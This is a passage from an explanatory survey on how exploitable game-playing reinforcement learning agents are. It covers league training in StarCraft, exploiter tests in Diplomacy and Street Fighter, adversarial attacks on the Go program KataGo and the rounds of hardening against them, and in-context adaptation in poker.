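ROA-Star's exploiters were more diverse than those of the rebuilt AlphaStar. Huang and colleagues had all the exploiters play the same opponent and compared the units and technologies they used. Their diversity measure is zero if any two exploiters in a league have identical profiles and rises as the profiles become more different. ROA-Star scored 0.229 and the rebuilt AlphaStar 0.002. Diversity helps only if the unusual strategies also win games. In a separate five-day test, main agents trained against guided exploiters were stronger than those trained against exploiters that followed randomly chosen build orders.

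### Recognising an attack in time

An agent that has trained against a surprise attack still needs to detect the attack before it happens. Huang and colleagues added a second network that infers an opponent's hidden plans from the units and buildings the agent has seen. They trained it on human games to predict how many units of each type the opponent has, what the opponent is researching and whether it has put important buildings outside its base. This network stays fixed during league training and passes its summary of the opponent to the agent.

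The same predictions provide a reward for scouting. Let $H(t)$ be the prediction error at time $t$, measured by cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the true answer a low probability. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives

$$r_{\text{scout}}=\max\left(0,\;H(t)-\min_{t<t'<t+30}H(t')\right)$$

If the error starts at 2.0 and falls to 1.4 at its lowest point, the reward is 0.6, even if the error later rises again. The reward does not penalize a rising error because predictions become harder as the game develops. The training program calculates the reward using what the opponent is actually doing, which the agent cannot see. After release, the agent no longer needs the reward. Its parameters stay fixed, and it adapts only to what it sees during the current game.

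Huang and colleagues tested the opponent model and scouting reward together on agents trained for five days, against opponents that each specialised in one strategy. Win rates rose by 6 to 10 percentage points against three of the four strategies. Against the fourth, which relies on Stalkers that can teleport short distances, the win rate rose from 22% to 52%. Agents trained with these additions also found new enemy buildings much sooner.

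### A worst case of 1% or 44%

To compare whole leagues, Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their re-implementation of AlphaStar for 10 days each on the same amount of hardware. They then had the two final main agents play 100 games against every agent in both leagues.

| Measure | Re-implemented AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's lowest win rate against any one opponent | 1% | 44% |
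| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The averages differ by only 14 points, but the lowest win rates differ much more. At least one opponent beat the AlphaStar agent almost every time, while no opponent in either league won much more than half its games against ROA-Star. The last row compares the two entire leagues, and their scores add up to 1.

The test favoured ROA-Star because the opponents included exploiters from its main agent's own league, which the AlphaStar agent had never met. None of the opponents had trained against the final, frozen version of either main agent, so a new exploiter trained against the frozen ROA-Star agent might push it well below 44%.

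The 1% figure is also weak evidence about DeepMind's finished agents, because in 10 days at Tencent's speed, a main agent trained for only about 5% as many steps as AlphaStar's did in 44 days. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, so there is no evidence that the advantage extends to other races or maps.

### Sixty games against professionals

Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star for 50 days, then tested it against Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, professionals ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder, these players knew what they were playing against and met it repeatedly. Each played 20 games in two sessions of ten, a week apart. They could study replays during the breaks, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to try different ways of finding the agent's weaknesses. Jieshi and MacSed chose a fee of 150 yuan for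 a win and 50 for a loss, while Cyan took a flat 100 per game.

The agent led all three players early on and would have beaten each of them in a best-of-three or best-of-five match, the format of most earlier tests of StarCraft agents. Its win rate later fell as the players learned more about it and tried other strategies. It tied Jieshi and MacSed 10–10 and beat Cyan 12–8.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the players found no strategy that could consistently beat the agent. The scores make it unlikely that anyone found such a strategy early on, because the agent would then have lost nearly all the remaining games. But 10 wins in 20 games is compatible with a true win rate from about 27% to 73%, and that range assumes a constant win rate, which doesn't fit the decline during the test.

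The totals make the agent look better than it was by the end. To win a best-of-five, it had to win three games before losing three, so in its remaining games against Jieshi and MacSed it won seven and lost at least eight to each. A reliable exploit found in the last few games would barely show in a total of 10–10.

Huang and colleagues also released a video of the agent stopping a professional's cannon rush by scouting it and responding quickly. In a separate test, the agent played two best-of-three matches against herO, who was the world's second-ranked Protoss player at the time. It won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1.

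These results are better evidence of robustness than AlphaStar's ladder games, because the three professionals were actively looking for weaknesses. But each had only 20 games. Tencent's hardware ran about 2,400 games at once for each agent in training, so an automated attacker with the same resources could play 2,400 games in the time it takes to play one, which is 40 times as many as the professionals played in total.

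## Measuring what a new exploiter can win

Before releasing a policy, a developer can train an automated attacker against it and measure how much the attacker wins. In a game too large to solve, this is the most direct evidence of exploitability available.

### The test and its limits

The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy exactly as it will run after release, including any randomisation and any search it does while playing.
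2. Train a new agent against this policy and no other opponent.
3. Freeze the new agent too, play a fresh set of games between them and record the new agent's average payoff.
4. Subtract what the value of the game would have given it.

The games in step 3 need to be fresh because a tester who saves many versions of the attacker and keeps the one with the best training score will partly be choosing the luckiest.

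Let $\hat\sigma$ be the trained exploiter. It is only one of the opponents that the definition of exploitability covers, so

$$\hat\varepsilon(\pi)=v-u(\pi,\hat\sigma)\;\le\;v-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)=\varepsilon(\pi)$$

Apart from sampling error, the test can underestimate exploitability but never overestimate it. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the game is even, then exploitability is at least $2w-1$ when an exploiter wins a share $w$ of its games. A win rate of 94% means exploitability is at least 0.88, where 1 is the worst possible. A win rate of 50% gives a bound of zero, which could mean that the policy has no weaknesses or that the exploiter failed to find them.

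A high score therefore proves that the policy has a weakness, but a low score may only mean that the attacker failed to find one. One way to check the attacker is to run it against a policy with a known weakness. If it fails there too, its failure against the hardened policy is weak evidence that the policy is robust.

Win rates inside a league can't replace a test against a new exploiter, because the main agent has trained against the league's exploiters. Elo ratings can't replace it either, because they average over whichever opponents the tester chose.

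### Humanoids that lost to an opponent on the ground

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) made this kind of attack well known with *Adversarial Policies*. They took policies that other researchers had trained by self-play to control simulated humanoid robots in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. They froze each policy and trained an attacker against it without access to its parameters. The attackers won reliably after training for less than 3% as many steps as their victims.

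Most of the exploiters won without playing well. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The attacking blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won almost every time. The attack had worked by giving the runner's network inputs unlike those in its training.

Gleave and colleagues also retrained the runner against its attacker. This protected it from that attacker, but a second attack beat the retrained runner in a new way, by tripping it. Later attacks on Go programs used the same approach.

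Timbers and colleagues developed the test as a general way to measure how much an exploiter can win against a policy in a large game. Poker researchers had already approximated worst-case opponents, but their methods relied on knowledge of poker. Timbers and colleagues' method, ISMCTS-BR, trains a network to play against the frozen policy and uses it to guide a search through possible continuations of the game. They tried it on agents for several games, including agents built like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Search makes the attacker stronger, which raises the lower bound on what an exploiter can win, but each attack then takes more compute.

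### How much depends on the attacker

Two teams attacked agents for Diplomacy, a board game in which players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA for a two-player version. DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top players, after a statistical correction for luck. The players could practise against it as often as they liked beforehand.

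Bakhtin and colleagues then held DORA fixed and trained three exploiters. Equal players would each score 50%.

| Exploiter | Win rate against DORA |
|---|---|
| Starts from DORA's networks and retrains only the one that evaluates positions | 65.7% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, with DORA as a black box | 77.0% |
| Starts from DORA's networks and retrains both evaluation and choice of moves | 90.5% |

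The first exploiter alone would have shown only that DORA's exploitability was at least 0.31. The third raised that lower bound to 0.81, and a better attacker might raise it again. Searching for additional moves during play made DORA slightly harder to exploit, cutting the strongest exploiter's win rate to 85.8%.

An agent can beat top players and still lose nine games in ten to an exploiter. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that exploiting a fixed agent in a game like this is much easier than training an agent that is hard to exploit, because the exploiter doesn't have to balance the probabilities of its own moves.

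*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) tested one exploiter against six copies of an agent in the full seven-player game. An equally strong player would win a seventh of the time, or about 14%. The strongest exploiters won 48% without training a new policy. Each turn, they sampled possible orders, tried them against samples of what the six copies might do, and chose the orders that led to the best position.

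Against one agent, the exploiter won more often when it took more samples of the opponents' orders per turn: about 30% of the time with one sample, 39% with two and 48% with four. It planned only one turn ahead, so a full best response could presumably win more.

Anthony and colleagues also tested exploiters against their agents at different points in training. A weaker exploiter, which relied on human-like moves and another agent's evaluation of positions, won less often as training went on. The strongest exploiter they found, which used the agent's own evaluations, did about as well at the end of training as it had earlier. Training had made the agents harder to exploit without access to their evaluations, but had done little to protect them from an exploiter with that access.

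These seven-player figures need careful interpretation because the minimax guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games. Anthony and colleagues note that agents could appear hard to exploit without being good at Diplomacy, for instance if they all played prearranged moves and united against anyone who deviated.

### What a test result should state

An exploiter's win rate is hard to interpret without the following details about the attack.

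| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Compute | A weakness that takes a thousandth of the policy's own training to find is a more urgent problem than one that takes ten times as much. A short attack that fails shows little. |
| Access | An attacker may see only the policy's moves, or also its parameters and evaluations. The second case shows what could happen if a copy leaked. |
| Algorithm | A method that suits the game can find weaknesses that a generic one misses. |
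| Starting point | An exploiter that starts as a copy of the policy can already play. One that starts from nothing may never learn enough to attack. |
| Number of seeds | Each seed is a separate training run with different random choices. The best run gives the tightest lower bound, and the average shows what a typical attack achieves. |

Changing one detail at a time also helps. DORA's black-box exploiter and its strongest exploiter differed in algorithm, access and starting point, so nobody can tell which difference caused the extra 13.5 percentage points.

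### League training in Street Fighter II

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied the test to league training itself in *FightLadder*. FightLadder is a set of fighting video games for comparing training methods. In the main experiment, both players controlled the same character, Ryu, in Street Fighter II. The agents saw only screen images. Each method trained separate policies for the left and right sides.

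All the methods started from the same policy, which had learned to fight the game's hardest built-in opponent using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. This policy also served as the single-player baseline. Li and colleagues froze the highest-rated policy from each method and trained a PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. Each pair of figures in the table gives the left side first.

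| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Single-player baseline | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Built-in opponent | – | 1,395 / 1,541 | – |

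Li and colleagues call the exploiter's win rate the policy's exploitability. With the same character on both sides, the best possible score is about 50% rather than zero, because even a perfect policy would lose about half its games to an equally good exploiter. League training lowered the win rate from 99% to 94%, only about a tenth of the way to 50%.

The league's left-side policy had the highest Elo rating in the experiment. On the right, both PSRO and the built-in opponent rated slightly above the league. Even on the left, Elo was a poor measure of exploitability. Independent PPO, which is ordinary self-play against the latest version, produced a right-side policy that the league's left-side policy should beat in about 95% of games, according to the Elo formula. But when each of these two policies faced its own new exploiter, the league's lost 94% of games and independent PPO's lost 91%.

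Independent PPO achieved this with about a fourteenth of the league's training steps. The differences between these methods are too small to rank them, because each figure comes from three seeds and some varied by five percentage points.

Results inside the league were misleading too. At one stage of training, the left-side main agent beat every right-side member of the league except the current right-side main agent. A developer who saw only these results could easily have thought the agent was robust.

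Li and colleagues interpret the results more favourably. They point out that the single-player baseline was easier to exploit than almost all the other policies, and conclude that methods such as league training and PSRO can improve robustness. The figures support a small improvement, but the baseline is a low standard because it had trained only against a scripted opponent, which never adapts. Independent PPO improved on it about as much as the league did, so the experiment gives no evidence that the league's exploiters caused the improvement.

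They also say that no method came close to an equilibrium. People could beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and timing low kicks. A chapter of Ding's 2026 Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, covers the same benchmark, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The experiment is a weak test of what a large league could achieve. All the training ran on one server with eight graphics cards. Each of AlphaStar's agents trained for about 1.9 × 10^11 steps, almost 300 times as many as FightLadder's league used on either side. Steps in different games aren't equivalent, but a league that can't rate clearly above the built-in opponent on both sides has probably not finished learning the game. FightLadder's league also had no human games to learn from. The results are most relevant to developers with similar resources, who can't assume that adding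 exploiters to training will produce a robust policy.

### Comparing methods by exact exploitability

In Diplomacy and Street Fighter, a stronger attacker might have changed the comparison between methods. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using five games small enough to compute exact best responses. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite edges of a board) in which players can't see each other's pieces. The fifth is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player.

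Each game has between about 6 million and 27 million information sets, thousands of times as many as Leduc poker, which most earlier studies of these methods used. Rudolph and colleagues argue that Leduc poorly represents large games because an agent can do well in it by learning very precise probabilities for a few recurring situations, whereas in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen. Their program computes a policy's exact exploitability in these games in about 30 to 90 seconds.

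They wanted to know whether methods built on game theory, such as neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, really do better than generic policy-gradient methods in self-play. A policy-gradient method adjusts a policy's parameters directly so that actions that lead to higher rewards become more likely. PPO is one example. Simple self-play of this kind tends to cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but Rudolph and colleagues suspected that two common additions could prevent this. One limits how much the policy changes in each update, and the other rewards it for staying random. A method called magnetic mirror descent includes both explicitly:

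$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The term with $\alpha$ pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\rho$, which can be uniformly random play. The last term keeps it close to the current policy $\pi_t$, and a smaller $\eta$ strengthens this pull. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who faces too much rock then shifts towards paper without playing it every time, so the opponent has less reason to switch entirely to scissors.

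Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms, three of them generic policy-gradient methods. For every combination of algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three seeds each, which took 5,250 runs. They then reran the best five settings for each combination with ten new seeds, which took another 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps.

The three policy-gradient methods did best overall and were about equally good. Neural fictitious self-play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was largely uncompetitive. It did poorly in three of the five games, and in one version of Hex it reached an equilibrium in some runs but not in others.

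In the other version of Hex, at least half of PSRO's settings in the first round ended with an exploitability of 1, the maximum. Only about a tenth got below 0.75. Rudolph and colleagues measured an approximate exploitability of around 0.20 for their version of magnetic mirror descent on the same game after 10 million steps. Training each of PSRO's responses for up to 20 times as long made the results worse, probably because the total number of steps was fixed, so PSRO could train fewer responses.

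Rudolph and colleagues expected this outcome and tuned the competing methods themselves, so they published every run and the code for others to check. They say they haven't proved their hypothesis. They tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play. In preliminary experiments, all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps. A short run probably hurts PSRO most, because it divides its steps among a population.

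The results may also explain why earlier studies found policy-gradient methods weak. The bonus for randomness worked best with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set the weight to 0.01 or less by default. Li and colleagues set it to zero for all their Street Fighter agents. A larger bonus might have made both independent PPO and the league harder to exploit.

### Why the result may not carry over to StarCraft

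Rudolph and colleagues count AlphaStar's method among the descendants of fictitious play, but they didn't test a league, and their games are very different from StarCraft. On a board with nine cells, an agent that plays partly at random will soon try every kind of plan. Trial and error rarely finds new strategies in StarCraft, so AlphaStar and ROA-Star relied on human games to supply them. A bonus for randomness can't replace those games.

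AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play also resembles the $\alpha$ term, with the imitation network as the reference policy $\rho$. Even with this penalty, AlphaStar agents trained by self-play alone were vulnerable to their own past versions, so self-play that works well in small games may still need a store of past opponents in a large one.

It is harder to say whether dedicated exploiters are also needed. AlphaStar's developers compared leagues with and without them, but didn't train a fresh exploiter against the resulting agents. The most informative experiment would train a league and a well-tuned self-play agent with the same amount of compute, freeze both, and then train the same kind of exploiter against each.

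## Repeated attack and defence in Go

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays well above the level of the best humans, so its weaknesses can't be explained by a general lack of skill. FightLadder's agents, by contrast, were not very good at their game, and more training might have removed some of their weaknesses. Researchers have attacked and patched KataGo repeatedly since 2022, in the most detailed test so far of hardening a superhuman agent.

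KataGo learned Go by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves, estimates the chance of winning, and guides a search of possible continuations before each move. Visits per move measure how much it searches.

### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a KataGo network from 2022 and trained an exploiter, which they call an adversary, to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it started from random parameters, it first played earlier versions of KataGo that searched little or not at all, then played stronger ones as its win rate rose.

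The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary had trained for 20.4 GPU-days (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% of KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, then repeated the attack.

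The second adversary exploited a much more serious weakness. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits. The attack took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo but plays Go badly, and even amateurs beat it. KataGo beats the amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues contrast this cycle with the argument in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger.

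In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that the attack begins when the adversary builds a small group that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the adversary then surrounds from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, usually by capturing the weak group inside it, but it keeps predicting a high chance of winning. The adversary eventually captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

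Human experts can learn the method and use it without a computer's help to consistently beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues report that an exploiter trained by Timbers and colleagues also beat a program of KataGo's type, winning 65% of its games against a private copy of AlphaZero that used 800 visits.

### Training on attack positions

David Wu, KataGo's developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions taken from the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged. The newer networks defended well against the original adversary.

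Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the patch also stopped new attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Several of them had worked on the original attack. The team mostly fine-tuned existing adversaries against the patched networks. The adversary always used 600 visits.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unpatched | Original cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
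| May 2023 | Original, fine-tuned by Wang and colleagues | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Second fine-tuned adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Second fine-tuned adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift adversary | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Second fine-tuned adversary | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift adversary | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Third fine-tuned adversary | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Third fine-tuned adversary | 65,536 | 56% |

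The May 2024 network did much better against the two older adversaries because Wu had added positions from both to KataGo's training in February. The third fine-tuned adversary then made the cyclic attack work again with a larger, elongated ring. It needed only 293 GPU-days of further training, or 0.7% of the 41,511 that KataGo had used by then. The share is 9% if we also count the training of the earlier adversaries it built on.

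Tseng and colleagues report in their introduction that a fine-tuned adversary beat this defence in 92% of games after training with 8% of the defence's compute. They don't give the visit count for that win rate, and the table shows how much the win rate depends on the visit count.

The gift adversary exploits a different kind of weakness by setting up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with the rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

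The patches probably reduced the number of attacks that work. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversaries' games and tried to repeat their attacks. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits when he copied the second fine-tuned adversary. When he copied the third, with its larger ring, he beat the same network on his third attempt, even though it was using 4,096 visits.

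### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had patched the program only after outsiders found an attack. Tseng and colleagues next tried to find the attacks themselves and train them away before anyone else could use them. They started from the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest self-play, until its win rate against that adversary stops improving.
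2. Freeze the defender and continue training the adversary against it.

Each defender, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained with, though it rarely reached 100%. The final defender also beat all the earlier adversaries, so the process did not cycle as self-play can. Tseng and colleagues attribute this partly to the memory that held the defender's training games, which happened to be large enough to keep every game from earlier rounds, much as fictitious play keeps a full record of past opponents.

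Tseng and colleagues then tested the final defender against three adversaries it had never played. One was the ninth adversary in the series, which they trained only for this test. The other two had no access to the defenders from earlier rounds. One of these started from the original cyclic adversary, and the other from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack and could beat the 2022 network only when that network barely searched.

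| Adversary's starting point | Compute, as a share of the final defender's | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, non-cyclic version | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Original cyclic adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Eighth adversary in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |

Of the three adversaries, the one that started from the early version is the closest to a fresh exploiter, yet it still learned a new form of the cyclic attack. It gets the defender to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a gap between them that an opponent normally can't separate. It finally threatens to split one of these joints. The defender protects the joint instead of capturing one of the many stones it could take, and loses the entire ring.

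The nine rounds gave little protection against this adversary at low visit counts. After about 500 GPU-days of training, it was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, which was less training than the original adversary had needed to beat the unhardened network. At 4,096 visits, however, the defender lost only 4% of games to it, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the 2022 network with the same amount of search.

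The ninth adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, so even extensive search did not make the defender safe. The earlier tests alone would have suggested that it did. More search helps most when the mistake and its punishment are only a few moves apart, as in the gift attack. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, so the search may not reach far enough ahead to find the danger.

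The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their defenders at 16 visits or more, so a developer who stopped after one of those rounds could have believed the problem was solved. But the ninth adversary later beat those defenders too. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. They also found training progress hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly discovered an attack that worked against a deep search.

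The hardening made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. The unhardened 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate the drop in strength at about 107 Elo points, which still leaves the defender clearly superhuman.

### What it cost to find and close the attacks

Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The ratio was even higher in some rounds, such as round 4, when the defender trained for 8 GPU-days and the adversary for 1,195.

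A developer who wants to close attacks in advance has to find them first, and so needs compute for both steps, although closing a known attack takes far less than finding one. An attacker has to find only one attack that the developer missed. Tseng and colleagues ran out of compute after nine rounds, having spent most of it searching for attacks.

The shares of compute in the table make attacks look cheaper than they are in one respect. The final defender's total of 28,296 GPU-days breaks down as follows:

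| Part of the final defender's total | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| KataGo's original training | 21,681 |
| The original cyclic adversary | 2,223 |
| Nine rounds of defence | 282 |
| The first eight rounds of attack | 4,110 |

More than three quarters of the total GPU-days went into making KataGo good at Go. Hardening it took about 6,600 GPU-days, including training the original adversary. The adversary that beat the defender in 81% of games at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the total but 21% of the compute used for hardening.

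The 26% for the ninth adversary, by contrast, overstates the compute used in the last round of attack, because it includes the original adversary and all nine rounds. The last round took only 1,005 GPU-days, or about 4% of the defender's total. An outsider could train the ninth adversary with that little compute only if the developer published or leaked the earlier ones.

### Changing the network

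Like most other strong Go programs at the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the problem.

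Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a Go program with a vision transformer from scratch. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate it is superhuman at 65,536 visits. At that setting, it lost 78% of its games to a fine-tuned version of the original adversary. The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

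This result shows that convolution alone does not explain the weakness, but it doesn't show how well the transformer could learn to defend against the attacks, because it had not trained on attack positions. The weakness also appeared early in training and became worse as the program grew stronger. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. An agent that only plays a copy of itself has little reason to explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way.

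*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results with a different design, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 24% for this mixed network and 70% for a purely convolutional one. But the games were recorded attacks on KataGo, and a new adversary trained against the mixed network could look for positions that this network in particular misjudges. Ju and colleagues also trained both networks on human games, so the comparison doesn't show what the mixed design would learn from self-play.

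KataGo has changed since these attacks. In May 2024, it began releasing stronger networks with a larger architecture, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because their software didn't support it. By August 2026, it had also released a transformer-based network. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but doesn't mention rings. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published results from training a new adversary against either kind of network. The win rates above are for networks from 2022 to 2024, and it is not known whether the newest ones are still vulnerable.

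### Would a league have done better?

The nine rounds resembled a very small league, with one main agent and one main exploiter. Unlike AlphaStar's main exploiters, the Go adversary always continued from its previous version instead of restarting. All nine of its attacks were cyclic, but they differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues did not test a league or PSRO, though they suggest that PSRO might automatically discover such attacks and train the agent to resist them. They also suggest defences that keep updating during play.

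The best argument for a broader population is that KataGo's defences worked well against every attack they were trained on. If defending against one attack takes so little compute, training against enough different attacks might eventually stop them all, and Tseng and colleagues consider this possible. Restarting the exploiters would probably have added variety, since the gift attack and the bamboo-joint attack both came from adversaries that started from the early, non-cyclic version.

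However, the number of attacks needed could be very large. A person who can defend against one ring attack can almost certainly defend against them all, because the differences between them don't affect the defence, but the hardened networks seem to learn each variant mostly separately. An attacker can vary the ring's size, shape and location, the group inside it, and the fights around it, so the number of combinations grows quickly. A broader population would protect the network against the whole class only if the extra examples led it to learn the general rule, and nine rounds were not enough for that.

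Compute is another obstacle. The adversaries took an average of about 570 GPU-days per round. At that rate, 80 attacks, the size of Czempin and Gleave's largest population, would take about 45,000 GPU-days, more than KataGo's entire training had taken by May 2024. In Laser Tag, a population of that size only delayed attackers. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute, for example by searching for harmful changes to a network's internal signals instead of playing out whole games.

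PSRO's mixture of policies would add protection only if the policies had different weaknesses. The ninth adversary successfully attacked every defender in the series, even at 4,096 visits, so drawing a defender at random before each game would have given little protection. The attacks also generalised better than the defences. The same adversary won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had gone through a separate hardening programme and which the adversary had never played.

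A league would therefore probably have blocked more variants of the cyclic attack and made the next attack take more compute, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to have eliminated the cyclic attack. Even a complete defence against rings would not have protected KataGo from the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring.

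## Adaptation after deployment

The KataGo networks kept losing to ring attacks until their developer trained and released new ones, whereas a person would have changed how they played after a few games. "Adaptation" can mean several different changes, so whether a deployed agent can respond sooner depends on what the developer has frozen.

### Three kinds of adaptation

An agent can update its parameters during use, as it did in training. Freezing the policy rules this out, but the agent can still change its behaviour through memory if its inputs include a record of earlier events, and its developers can still repair the policy and release a new version.

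| Kind of adaptation | What changes | When it takes effect | Possible with a frozen policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates during use | The network's parameters | During or between games | No |
| Memory | The network's inputs | Within a game, or from one game to the next | Yes |
| Repair by the developers | The released version | At the next release | Yes, because each version stays frozen |

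Vinyals and colleagues built an LSTM into AlphaStar's network. The LSTM carries information from one step to the next, so AlphaStar can respond to an army it scouted five minutes earlier. This memory lasts for only one game, so a returning opponent faces the same policy again.

A policy that remembers earlier games is still a fixed rule. If it remembers up to 100 games, an attacker can treat 100 games as one long game and train an exploiter on it. The long game is harder to search, but whatever the attacker learns stays valid, as with any frozen policy. An attacker who can open a new account can also start again against a policy that doesn't recognise them.

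In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax guarantee makes an equilibrium policy safe without adapting. Other policies may need to adapt to stop losing to an opponent who has found a weakness. Any policy, including an equilibrium one, can also adapt to win more from weak opponents. Most of the recent research is about this second kind of adaptation, so it gives only indirect evidence about recovering from an exploiter.

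### Training a policy to use its memory

Before freezing a policy, developers can train it to adapt. In the earlier example of a ten-throw match against an opponent who repeats one unknown throw, a policy with memory of previous throws wins nine points on average, while one without memory breaks even.

Reinforcement learning can find such a policy if training consists of whole matches against varied opponents. The aim is

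$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\sigma\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of training opponents and $h_t$ is the record of the match before game $t$. After release only $h_t$ changes. Researchers call this in-context adaptation. The policy learns to recognise and answer the kinds of opponent in $D$, and nothing in the formula guarantees a good answer to any other kind.

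*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains a poker agent this way. It starts from the design of AlphaHoldem, an earlier agent that sees only the current hand, and adds a transformer that reads the completed hands against the same opponent. The transformer first summarises each hand and then looks for patterns across the summaries. Separate parts of the network handle the cards and bets of the current hand.

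The agent trained against opponents from three pools:

- a small league of its highest-rated past versions
- handwritten players with obvious flaws, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds
- a store of other past versions, which could also remember earlier hands and adapt to the agent

The main tests used Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. Murgoci and colleagues measured the trained agent's winnings with the history visible, then hid the history from the same agent. The table also gives the average winnings, in big blinds per hand, of an equilibrium policy and of an exact best response to each opponent.

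| Leduc opponents | Equilibrium policy | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem, history visible | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 used in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
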